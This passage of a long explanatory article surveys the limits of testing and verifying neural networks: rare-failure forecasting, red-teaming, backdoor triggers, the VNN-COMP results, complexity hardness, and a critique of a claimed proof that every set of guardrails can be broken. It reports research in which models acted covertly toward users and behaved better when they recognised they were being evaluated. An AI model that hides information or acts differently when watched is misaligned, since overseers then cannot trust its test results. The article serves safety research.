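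Waymo, which operates driverless cars in several American cities, reports more than 270 million fully autonomous miles to the end of June 2026. By the company's own analysis, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been. Waymo has now driven nearly the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's easiest calculation about deaths, but that distance would be enough only if nobody had died. It also drove those miles in ordinary operation on public roads rather than in tests before release.

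*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that this kind of calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Nobody would put a car on the road without many precautions, so it is more realistic to ask how much driving adds to the confidence those precautions justify. The objection is fair, but the confidence held before driving needs support too. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses are often wrong when they claim that accidents are improbable enough for operation to be authorised.

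### When somebody chooses the inputs

Suppose a malware detector works perfectly except that it calls a file harmless whenever a certain eight-byte field holds one particular value. Eight bytes are 64 bits, so the field has $2^{64}$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, possible values. A tester who tries random values at a billion a second will wait on average

$$\frac{2^{64}}{10^9}\ \text{seconds} \approx 585\ \text{years}$$

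to hit the one that matters. After a year of this, the tester will probably have about $3 \times 10^{16}$ clean tests, and the rule of three will give an upper bound of about one failure in $10^{16}$. The bound is perfectly correct for random values. But an attacker who knows the value needs only one attempt, and can then put it in every malicious file. Someone who planted the weakness during training, as a backdoor, would know it from the start.

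Testing a system on attacks instead of ordinary inputs is useful, but the result covers only the attacks that somebody tried. Goodfellow and Papernot note that a model can resist a quick method of generating adversarial examples and still fail against a slower one that takes more computation. A defence may also look strong because the tester implemented the attack badly. Partly for this reason, they built CleverHans, a library of standard attacks and defences that makes results from different laboratories comparable. The library cannot include adaptive attacks that people have yet to design against particular defences.

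A tester could also draw at random from a collection of past attacks and apply the rule of three, but the bound would hold only for future attacks of the same kind in the same proportions. Attackers repeat what works and drop what fails, so the proportions change as soon as an attack succeeds. Even if the proportions stayed fixed, a small failure rate would offer little protection against repeated attempts. An attacker who can make 10,000 independent attempts against a system with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

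### Searching instead of sampling

Testers can often find failures much faster by searching for them deliberately, as in the maze experiment that Kohli and colleagues describe. In red-teaming, people or other programs use whatever they know about a system to try to make it misbehave.

A failed search is harder to interpret because the red team did not draw its inputs from any fixed distribution, so the rule of three does not apply. Ten thousand failed attempts by experts who know the system well may be much better evidence than the same number of random queries, or they may all be variations on an idea that was never going to work. Any conclusion depends on a judgement about how well the team searched.

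Automated search has similar limits. A program can adjust a prompt step by step to make a bad output more likely, or developers can fine-tune a copy of the model to bring the behaviour out. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that such methods can miss a behaviour by searching over the wrong kind of input or by getting stuck before reaching the worst case. They can also find failures too rare to occur in practice, though these still matter in security because an attacker could run the same search and use what it finds.

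*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) proves a more general limit on testing with random samples. In its setting, a referee has to choose the more accurate of two models with help from two competing advisers, one of whom is honest. If the referee learns the correct answers only for randomly drawn inputs, then even with powerful advisers it needs at least about $1/\eta$ of those inputs to guarantee that the model it chooses has an error rate within $\eta$ of the better model's.

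The referee can do far better if it can choose which input to check and knows the distribution of inputs. The advisers then do most of the computation, and when they disagree, the referee checks a single disputed case to decide which one to believe. However, Canetti and colleagues show that the advisers may need exponential computing time to achieve the most precise guarantees. They also measure error as an average over a distribution, so an extremely rare failure could still go undetected.

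### Forecasting rare behaviour

Jones and colleagues tried to extract more information from each test. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same query might produce 99 refusals and one harmful answer. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of 1% will usually pass a single test, and would then look the same in a pass-or-fail record as a query that never produces the behaviour.

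Their method first estimates this probability, $p$, for each test query. It then converts $p$ into a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ rises and spreads out the very small values. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If a fraction $1/n$ of queries score above $\psi$, then for large $n$

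$$\ln\frac{1}{n} \approx a\psi + b.$$

The researchers fit the constants $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line. They can then use 1,000 test queries to estimate how dangerous the worst of 100,000 queries will be, even if none of the 1,000 produced the behaviour.

They tested this mainly on models that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024, using machine-written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings they tried for the worst query, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores underestimated the risk 72% of the time.

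A factor of ten is a large margin, and some forecasts missed by much more. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the same forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. These experiments mostly measured the chance of one exact sentence, which was often tiny. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude in a smaller, more realistic experiment that sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword.

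The method can also estimate the total risk from many queries that would each look safe in a test. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

All of this assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries the model receives in use. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model, and they checked forecasts only up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but testing this directly would be too expensive to be practical.

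Such a forecast can miss a flaw like the eight-byte weakness. Extrapolation works when moderately bad queries give some indication of how bad the worst ones will be. If a detector behaves perfectly for every value but one, the ten highest scores in a test set give no indication of the exception.

### What a clean record supports

A model can also behave differently in tests than in use because it sometimes recognises that it is being tested. In September 2025, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on training meant to stop models from acting covertly, for example by withholding relevant information from users. The rate of covert actions in tests of OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned being evaluated, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. The researchers therefore could not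 rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement.

Testing can still give developers very good reasons not to release a model. Although no practical number of passed tests could prove that an AI agent will always stay within its authorised scope, a few failures in several thousand internal tests can be enough to justify holding it back, because they refute the claim that it reliably stays within scope.

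If a model passes $n$ tests without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about $3/n$. This bound applies to that version of the model, for inputs drawn in the same way and failures judged by the same method. It may be enough where nobody is trying to cause a failure. The developer of a malware detector also needs some reason to think that attackers cannot find or produce the inputs on which it fails, and another million clean tests from the same source would not provide one.

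## How far can mathematical proof of a network's behaviour reach?

Formal verification, unlike testing, can cover every input in a stated set, including those no attacker has thought of yet. A program called a verifier tries to prove that the network's output meets a stated condition for every input in the set. Verifiers can do this for some networks with millions of parameters, but the proof can take an enormous amount of computation, and many important requirements cannot be written as a condition on the outputs for a defined set of inputs.

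Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, express the task as a maximisation. Let $f$ be the network, $S$ the set of inputs, and $\psi$ a function that is positive whenever an output breaks the condition. The largest violation anywhere in the set is

$$V = \sup_{x \in S} \psi(f(x)),$$

and the property holds exactly when $V \le 0$. Computing $V$ exactly is difficult, so many verifiers, like the method that Kohli and colleagues describe, compute an upper bound $C$ instead. The property is proved if $C \le 0$ and remains open if $C > 0$. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it also settles every property it is given, however long that takes.

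### Bounding the output

Most of the networks in this research consist largely of ReLU units. Each unit forms a weighted sum $s$ of its inputs and outputs $\text{ReLU}(s) = \max(s, 0)$, so positive numbers pass through unchanged and negative ones become zero. If each input $x_i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$, the weights are $w_i$ and the constant term is $b$, the largest possible sum is

$$\overline{s} = b + \sum_{w_i > 0} w_i u_i + \sum_{w_i < 0} w_i l_i.$$

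Swapping $u_i$ and $l_i$ gives the smallest value. Interval bound propagation makes this calculation for every unit, layer by layer, to get a range for the output. The method is sound and takes little computation, but the range is often much too wide.

A network with two units is enough to show why. Let

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x), \qquad x \in [-1, 1].$$

Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so interval propagation gives $[0, 2]$ for $y$. But $y$ is the absolute value of $x$, and its true range is $[0, 1]$. The interval is too wide because the method does not track that both units receive the same $x$, so it allows both to be 1 at once. As a result, it does not prove the claim "$y$ is at most 1.5", although the claim is true. In the notation above, $V = -0.5$ and $C = 0.5$.

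A verifier can avoid this problem by splitting the input range at 0. For $x$ in $[0, 1]$, the second unit outputs 0, so $y$ is at most 1. For $x$ in $[-1, 0]$, the first unit outputs 0, and $y$ is again at most 1. These two cases cover every $x$ in the range, which proves the claim.

Linear bound propagation can prove it without splitting. When a unit's sum lies between $-1$ and $1$, its output never rises above the straight line $(s+1)/2$. Substituting $x$ and $-x$ for $s$ gives

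$$y \le \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{-x+1}{2} = 1.$$

The two occurrences of $x$ cancel because the method carries formulas through the network instead of plain numbers. Its bounds can still be too loose. The network $\text{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ never exceeds 0.5 on $[-1, 1]$, but straight-line bounds of this kind only give an upper limit of 0.75. Splitting the interval at 0 again gives the exact limit of 0.5.

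### Branch and bound

Branch and bound is a general method for verifying a property by splitting the input set. The verifier first computes a bound for the whole set. If that bound doesn't settle whether the property holds, the verifier splits the set and computes a bound for each part, and it keeps splitting until it has proved the property for the whole set or found an input that violates it.

The verifier can also split on the units. A ReLU unit is undecided if its sum could be positive or negative, and the verifier can treat these as separate cases. Once every unit is decided, the network is a linear function, and the verifier can find its exact maximum using linear programming. This makes the method complete, but $n$ undecided units can require $2^n$ cases, which is about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 units.

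The number of cases needed depends heavily on which bounds are used. A larger network might pass each of $n$ separate inputs through its own copy of the two-unit network and add the results. Its true maximum is $n$, but intervals give $2n$, and splitting an input at 0 lowers that bound by only 1. Proving with intervals that the total is at most $n$ therefore means splitting every input, which produces 1,048,576 parts when $n$ is 20. The straight-line bounds prove the same claim in one pass. Much of the progress in verification has come from reducing the number of cases rather than checking them faster.

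### Solvers and the aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues took another approach in 2017 with Reluplex, which expresses the network and the property as constraints. It searches for values that satisfy the network's constraints but violate the property. If none exist, the property holds. Reluplex extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints, with rules for ReLU units, and splits a unit into cases only when necessary.

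"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" tested its method by checking ten properties on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs describing the positions and movements of two aircraft. One property requires that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The checks took between seconds and days, and some did not finish.

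These networks are now an easy benchmark. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 combinations of network and property within a limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A failed proof can be useful, because a complete verifier can return an exact situation in which the network violates the property.

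One of the three was alpha-beta-CROWN, which also won the competition overall. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. The "alpha" part adjusts the slopes of the bounding lines to tighten the final bound, and the "beta" part builds the case splits into the same calculation. For smaller networks, it can also pass the problem to a commercial solver. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, stores combinations of active and inactive units that have led to contradictions so it can avoid repeating them.

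Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, is also a solver-based verifier. Its developers contributed one of the competition benchmarks, but the tool was not ranked in 2025 or 2026, so the results do not allow a direct comparison.

### What verifiers proved in 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition whose organisers run every verifier on rented computers of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. The main track in 2026 contained 3,373 problems on 467 networks, with time limits that averaged between 20 seconds and 20 minutes depending on the benchmark. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN proved 1,982 properties, disproved 1,182, gave one incorrect answer and left 208 unsettled. The table shows its results on seven of the benchmarks.

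| Task | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ten rules about the advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | Same class throughout a box of numerical inputs | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Malware classification | 102,000 to 1.5 million | Not described | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes keep the label | 127 | 33 | 40 |
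| Photographs, vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 per colour value keep the label | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 905,000 to 1.7 million | Small changes keep the label | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all of them keep the label | 18 | 0 | 0 |

These counts are not a success rate for networks in general, because the people who propose benchmarks choose the difficulty. For the transformers and the 100-class photographs, they removed problems that a simple method could already solve. Tools settled all 150 malware problems, but SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, settled 149 of them. The organisers had not yet obtained a description of the properties being checked, so readers cannot tell from the report whether those properties matter to an attacker.

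VGG-16, with 138 million parameters, was also the largest network in the 2025 competition, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The language model Gopher has about 2,000 times as many. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The competition's transformers, which use the same basic architecture as modern language models, were tiny, with two or three layers, and alpha-beta-CROWN still left more than a third of their problems unsettled. Transformers contain operations that are more complicated than ReLU units and harder to bound tightly.

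Verification is getting faster even where the largest network that can be verified stays the same size. In 2025, the alpha-beta-CROWN team added a method for discarding parts of the input set that cannot contain a violation. Kaulen and colleagues report the team's claim that this more than halved the running time when verifying the stability of neural controllers.

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, though this makes them somewhat less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained this way. One labelled 83.54% of ordinary test photographs correctly, and a verifier could prove that 66.04% were labelled correctly under every change of up to 2/255 in each colour value. For another, trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.19% and 35.49%. Even with 1,000 seconds for each photograph, alpha-beta-CROWN could not settle 2,994 of 60,000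 cases across the six networks. For the worst network, it left 14.33% of cases unsettled.

### Checking the verifier

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. One of the 2026 benchmarks contains counterexamples placed where ordinary searches tend to miss them, and alpha-beta-CROWN gave its one incorrect answer on that benchmark. The organisers classed 94 of NeuralSAT's results as incorrect or missing a counterexample, 86 of them on the sentence classifiers.

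On the vision transformers, a verifier called ACT claimed to have proved all 200 properties, while alpha-beta-CROWN managed 123. This might be a breakthrough, but the benchmark is a weak check on that claim because its designers had removed almost every problem with a known counterexample. Ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks failed the organisers' checks, so its perfect score needs independent confirmation. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check. The second-placed verifier, Vibecheck, strengthens the case for this requirement. Its developers built it in two months using Anthropic's Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and it gave no incorrect answers in the main track.

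Rounding is another problem. Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer running the network rounds at every step. An output very close to the boundary can fall on one side in theory and on the other in practice, and the order of the additions can affect the result. PyRAT, which came third, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. A proof that ignores rounding strictly applies only to an idealised version of the deployed network.

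### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives up certainty so that it can work on much larger models. It builds a new classifier that makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, runs the original network on every noisy copy and returns the most common answer. The method does not analyse the network's internal calculations.

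Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 how far an attacker can move the input without changing this answer. Suppose the leading class has probability at least $p_A$ under the noise, and every other class has probability at most $p_B$. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every input within Euclidean distance

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

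where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Taking $p_B = 1 - p_A$, the most pessimistic case, simplifies this to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The reason is that the noise clouds around two nearby inputs overlap. Moving the input by a distance $d$ can lower the leading class's probability from $p_A$ to no less than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma)$, which stays above one half until $d$ reaches $R$.

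The developer has to estimate $p_A$ by sampling, so the rule of three applies again. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, $p_A$ is at least about 0.997 with 95% confidence, and the radius is about $2.75\sigma$. With 10,000 unanimous copies it is about $3.43\sigma$, so using ten times as many copies extends the radius by only a quarter. The developer can ask for more than 95% confidence, but some chance of a false certificate always remains. This chance comes from the developer's own random noise, so the calculation remains valid when an attacker chooses the input, whereas an ordinary test score does not.

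The certified distances are small. VGG-16 takes 150,528 colour values, and changing each by 1/255 of the full range, which is hard to see, moves the image by a Euclidean distance of about 1.52. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 1,000 noisy copies that all receive the same label, the certified radius is about 1.37, too small to cover this change. More noise would extend the radius but make the pictures harder to classify. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which must run the network many times for each answer. Adding noise makes little sense for malware, because random changes to a file's header sizes do not resemble anything an attacker would do.

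### How hard the problem is in the worst case

The difficulty of exact verification comes partly from the problem itself. Reachability is the question of whether some input in a given set leads to an output in a forbidden region. Katz and colleagues showed that this question is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Sälzer and Lange later repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem is this hard even with one hidden layer.

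NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a "yes", given the right evidence. For reachability, the evidence is a list of which units are active, because linear programming can then quickly determine whether a suitable input exists. NP-complete questions are the hardest in NP, and no known method solves any of them quickly in every case. Verification is in a related class, co-NP, where the evidence supports a "no" instead, because a single counterexample shows that a property fails.

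The proof of hardness encodes logic problems as networks. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) gives a version that starts from a logical formula made of $m$ clauses. He builds a ReLU network that takes an assignment of true and false, written as ones and zeros, and outputs the number of clauses it satisfies. Fractional inputs never produce a higher output than the ones and zeros they round to, so the output stays at or below $m - 1$ for every input exactly when no assignment satisfies the whole formula. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve these NP-complete problems quickly too.

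Wurm then classifies several security properties of ReLU networks. These four are all co-NP-complete:

- Non-interference means that the output does not depend on the secret part of the input.
- Monotonicity means that raising a particular input never lowers the output.
- Counterfactual fairness means that changing a protected attribute never changes the classification.
- The inversion property concerns privacy. It holds if all inputs that lead to a given range of outputs lie within a certain distance of one another, so that anyone who sees such an output learns roughly what the input was.

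They are no harder, in complexity terms, than the robustness questions that verifiers already answer. But Wurm argues that exact non-interference is the wrong requirement for a trained model. If the secret correlates with anything in the training data, the model will almost certainly depend on it slightly, though usually not enough to matter. The useful requirement is that the output should not depend appreciably on the secret, and he places that requirement one level higher in complexity.

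That level is called $\Sigma_2^P$, the class of questions about whether some choice works against every possible response. Detecting a backdoor trigger is complete for this class. A trigger here is a patch, with values from a fixed list, that makes the network give the attacker's chosen answer whatever the rest of the input is. Checking even one proposed patch is a full verification problem. Under a standard assumption, no method can settle every case with a reasonable (polynomial) number of ordinary robustness queries. Wurm also shows that searching over continuous patch values can find "triggers" that no permitted patch could produce. Cryptographic results about undetectable backdoors are separate, because they concern backdoors that somebody has deliberately hidden.

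Uncertainty about the weights changes the problem more fundamentally. A verifier normally treats weights as fixed numbers, but radiation or an attacker can flip bits in a chip's memory, and analog chips store every weight slightly inaccurately. If two successive weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ are uncertain, the output contains the product $w_1 w_2 x$, which is not linear in the unknowns. Wurm proves that deciding whether such errors could cause a forbidden output is complete for $\exists\mathbb{R}$, the class of problems reducible to whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This class contains NP, and nobody has shown that it lies within the polynomial hierarchy, the series of classes that begins with NP and co-NP and continues with $\Sigma_2^P$.

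The result holds even if every unit just passes on its sum, a kind of network for which the usual verification questions are easy. It also holds for very small errors, so more accurate chips would not remove the difficulty. The proof requires some weights to be used in two places, as they are in many image networks. Wurm leaves open the case in which each weight is used only once.

### What worst-case hardness leaves open

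A particular network may still be easy to verify, for example because it has few undecided units or because the property holds by a wide margin. The hardness results show only that no method is fast on every network as networks grow, provided that P is not equal to NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. The 2026 competition included 100 networks that encoded logic puzzles with up to 100 variables in much the same way as the hardness proofs do, and four verifiers solved all of them.

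The hard cases also cannot be dismissed as rare accidents. If they were, adding a little random noise to every weight before verification begins should usually remove them. But Wurm describes a result by Soltanalian that even with this noise, no sound and complete verifier is fast on average unless another widely held assumption about computation is false.

Gokavarapu and colleagues state unconditionally that, for some families of networks, every complete verifier needs exponential time in the worst case. This is generally expected but unproven, and a proof would also show that P is not equal to NP, which is still an open problem. For ReLU networks with fixed weights, the problem is at least decidable, since a complete verifier with unlimited time would settle every property stated in linear terms.

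### Properties nobody can write down

A faster computer would not help with requirements that nobody can state. The property "small changes do not alter the label" takes one line:

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon.$$

The local robustness property is defined using only the network $f$, a particular input $x$ and a chosen number $\varepsilon$, all of which are available to the verifier. The definition does not include what malware is or whether $x$ was labelled correctly. If the detector wrongly classifies a harmful file as benign, a successful proof shows that it makes the same mistake on every file within $\varepsilon$ of it.

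Proving that a detector recognises malware would mean proving that $f(x)$ is "malicious" exactly when $x$ belongs to $M$, the set of harmful files. Nobody can define $M$ as a mathematical condition on the detector's 2,568 input numbers, which is why people train detectors. Those numbers may not even contain enough information to tell whether a file is harmful. For example, a backup program and ransomware can both encrypt a folder, and the difference is whether the owner agreed to it.

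In the aircraft rules, an engineer can write "directly ahead and approaching" as a range of numbers because the five inputs have plain physical meanings, but no one can define "contains a car" in terms of colour values. Some of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe therefore use a second network as part of the specification. In one, a network generates a picture of a car at a requested distance, and another network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier tries to prove that the estimate stays close to the request. If it succeeds, the two networks agree, but the picture might still not show a car at that distance.

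The sentence classifiers have a similar weakness. One is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The researchers generated rewordings of each question, converted them into lists of 30 numbers with a language model, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier then proved that the classifier gave the right answer everywhere in the box. The box contains infinitely many points, but most correspond to no sentence that anyone would write. A rewording that the researchers did not generate may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

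## Is complete verification impossible in principle?

Several papers claim to prove that nobody can fully verify an AI system. Most adapt results from logic about all programs, or all provable statements, at once. Whether such a result applies to one finished model with fixed parameters depends on the result's assumptions, which summaries often leave out.

### Rice's theorem

A semantic property of a program concerns what the program computes rather than how it is written. An example is never printing a forbidden message. By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given semantic property, unless every program has the property or none does.

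The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops (the halting problem). Suppose somebody had a checker that always correctly decided whether a program would ever print the forbidden message. To find out whether some program $P$ stops, they could write a new program that runs $P$ silently and prints the message if $P$ finishes. The new program prints the message exactly when $P$ stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem and therefore cannot exist.

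The theorem concerns checkers that must be right about every program, including programs that can run forever and use unlimited memory. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) cautions that the theorem does not rule out deciding whether a particular function has a property. For example, it is easy to prove that a program whose only instruction is to print "benign" never prints anything else.

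Rice's theorem implies that no sound verifier can certify every safe program. If a program can print the forbidden message, running it on every input will eventually reveal this. A sound verifier that eventually certified every safe program would settle the remaining cases, so the two procedures together would decide whether any program is safe, which the theorem rules out. The claim in the title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) is compatible with certifying a great many safe programs, possibly including the one a company wants to deploy.

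A fixed network is much simpler than an arbitrary program because it performs a limited number of calculations and then stops. If each of the malware detector's 2,568 input numbers takes up 32 bits, there are $2^{82{,}176}$ possible inputs. A chatbot with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a limit of 1,000 tokens per prompt has about $10^{5000}$ possible prompts. Nobody could try them all, but both numbers are finite, so there is an algorithm that decides any precisely stated property of these systems. Random choices of words do not change this, because one can treat the random numbers as part of the input.

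*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) concludes from Rice's theorem that the alignment of an arbitrary AI model is undecidable. The paper adds that developers could still build infinitely many provably aligned systems from provably aligned operations, and it proposes requiring every system to stop after finitely many steps.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes the broader claim that a "Turing-complete AGI", a system able to carry out any computation if it has enough memory, could be safe without anyone being able to prove it. The paper combines Rice's theorem with Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. An AI agent that writes its own programs and has memory that can grow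 without limit might be such a system. But a developer can limit the agent's memory and running time, and even without those limits, a proof may exist for that particular agent.

### Transformers with unlimited input

In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied transformer encoders that read a whole sequence of symbols, with no limit on its length, and either accept or reject it. They asked whether an algorithm could determine, for every such encoder, whether it accepts at least one sequence. Many verification tasks reduce to this question. For example, checking that a filter never accepts a message with a certain flaw means determining whether there is a flawed message that it accepts.

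They proved that no algorithm can answer this for every encoder, using a puzzle about tiles. The puzzle consists of a finite set of tiles and rules about which may be neighbours. The task is to decide whether a triangular pattern, with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on, can obey the rules and have a given first and last tile. No algorithm solves every such puzzle, because the rows can represent successive steps of a computation. A complete pattern then exists only if the computation stops, which no algorithm can determine for every computation.

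Sälzer and colleagues write the pattern as a sequence, row by row, and construct a four-layer encoder that accepts the sequence exactly when the pattern is valid. The vertical neighbour of a tile in row $r$ comes $r$ places later in the sequence. The encoder can compare the two tiles through its attention mechanism, which combines information from different positions. An algorithm that could tell whether such an encoder accepts any sequence at all would therefore solve the tile puzzle.

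The construction needs sequences of any length and arithmetic that gets more precise as the sequences get longer. It also uses "hardmax" attention, which gives weight only to the highest-scoring positions. Practical models usually use "softmax", which gives every position some weight, and Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for softmax.

The question becomes decidable if the input's length is limited, because a verifier could in principle try every sequence. It also becomes decidable if the encoder stores each number in a fixed number of bits, as real computers do. The encoder can then distinguish only a limited number of situations, so any long enough accepted sequence contains a stretch whose removal would not change the result. If the encoder accepts anything, it therefore accepts a sequence whose length is at most exponential in the encoder's size, and a verifier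 has to search only up to that length.

This can still take an enormous amount of computation. At fixed precision, and with no restriction on how the encoder represents positions, the problem is NEXPTIME-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in exponential time. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that deciding whether a fixed-precision transformer accepts any sequence, or whether two of them accept the same sequences, is EXPSPACE-complete. This places both problems among the hardest that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. Unlike the conclusion that ReLU networks are hard to verify in the worst case, neither result depends on the unproven assumption that P is not equal to NP.

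Deployed language models have fixed precision and limited input, so the undecidability result does not apply to them. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) warns that its conclusions about what infinitely precise transformers cannot compute do not extend directly to finite ones. The hardness results are relevant, but as with ReLU networks, a particular model could be much easier to verify than the worst case. Researchers have not explored this much, and in April 2026 *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* reported only a few known works on verifying transformers.

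### Can the right prompt break every set of guardrails?

In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against all adversarial prompts. NIST said there would always be ways to make an AI disregard its rules, and trade press articles such as Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) repeated this. The proof is in Vassilev's paper *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026), published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May.

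Vassilev considers the set of prompts that a policy blocks as unacceptable. This set is infinite if prompts can be any length, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by adding harmless text. A checker is a program that accepts a statement only when given a valid proof of it. Vassilev's main theorem is that, for any checker, there is a true statement about the policy that the checker can never verify.

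The proof uses the statement "every algorithm that outputs $x$ is of length $> n$", where $x$ is a blocked prompt. The Kolmogorov complexity of $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, whereas a million random digits usually need a program almost as long as one that lists them.

Suppose the checker could verify that some blocked prompt has a complexity of more than a million bits. Someone could then write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until it finds such a prompt, and prints it. This program might need 10,000 bits for the search and the checker, plus 20 bits to write the number one million. A program of 10,020 bits would print a prompt that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. So the checker can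 never verify such a statement, although infinitely many such statements are true, because short programs can print only finitely many prompts. This is essentially a theorem Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, and the argument is sound for an ideal system with prompts of unlimited length.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this does not follow from the proof. Nobody can prove how long a program must be to print $x$, but whether the guardrails block $x$ is a separate question. In this proof they do block it, because the search covers only prompts in $\Gamma_\Pi$. Earlier in the paper, Vassilev gives a more relevant example of a statement to check, that $x$ is an adversarial prompt the policy deems unacceptable, but the proof never shows that any such statement is unprovable.

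A filter that refuses every prompt is a counterexample to the announced conclusion. It blocks infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies, and the checker cannot verify the high complexity of some prompts. Yet no prompt gets past the filter. A less extreme filter could accept only 1,000 approved questions, and deciding what it should block would still be trivial. Neither filter would make a very useful chatbot, but usefulness is not a condition of the theorem.

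Vassilev gives a separate proof, with two cases, for real systems with limited prompts. In one case, short programs can print every blocked prompt, so the statement about complexity is false. A sound checker never verifies a false statement, but proving the theorem requires a true statement that the checker cannot verify. The other case again shows only that a checker cannot establish a prompt's complexity.

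Nobody appears to have published a criticism of the proof, so Vassilev has not had a chance to answer these objections. Attackers have broken through many sets of guardrails, which is a good reason to expect weaknesses in the next set and to follow NIST's advice to keep monitoring and updating guardrails. The theorem adds little to the evidence from these past attacks.

### Complex behaviour that is easy to check

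*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) builds on Vassilev's paper and covers outputs as well as prompts. Hasan encodes an input, the system's output and the policy as a single string $x$, and writes $P(x)$ for the claim that the output complies with the policy. He assumes that compliant strings are common enough that, for some constant $d$ and infinitely many lengths $m$, they make up at least $2^{m-d}$ of the $2^m$ strings of length $m$. Fewer than $2^{m-d}$ strings have Kolmogorov complexity below $m-d$, so at each of these lengths some compliant string has complexity of at least $m-d$.

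He then proves that, for any fixed sound verifier and all large enough $n$, no statement of the form

$$P(x) \wedge K(x) > n$$

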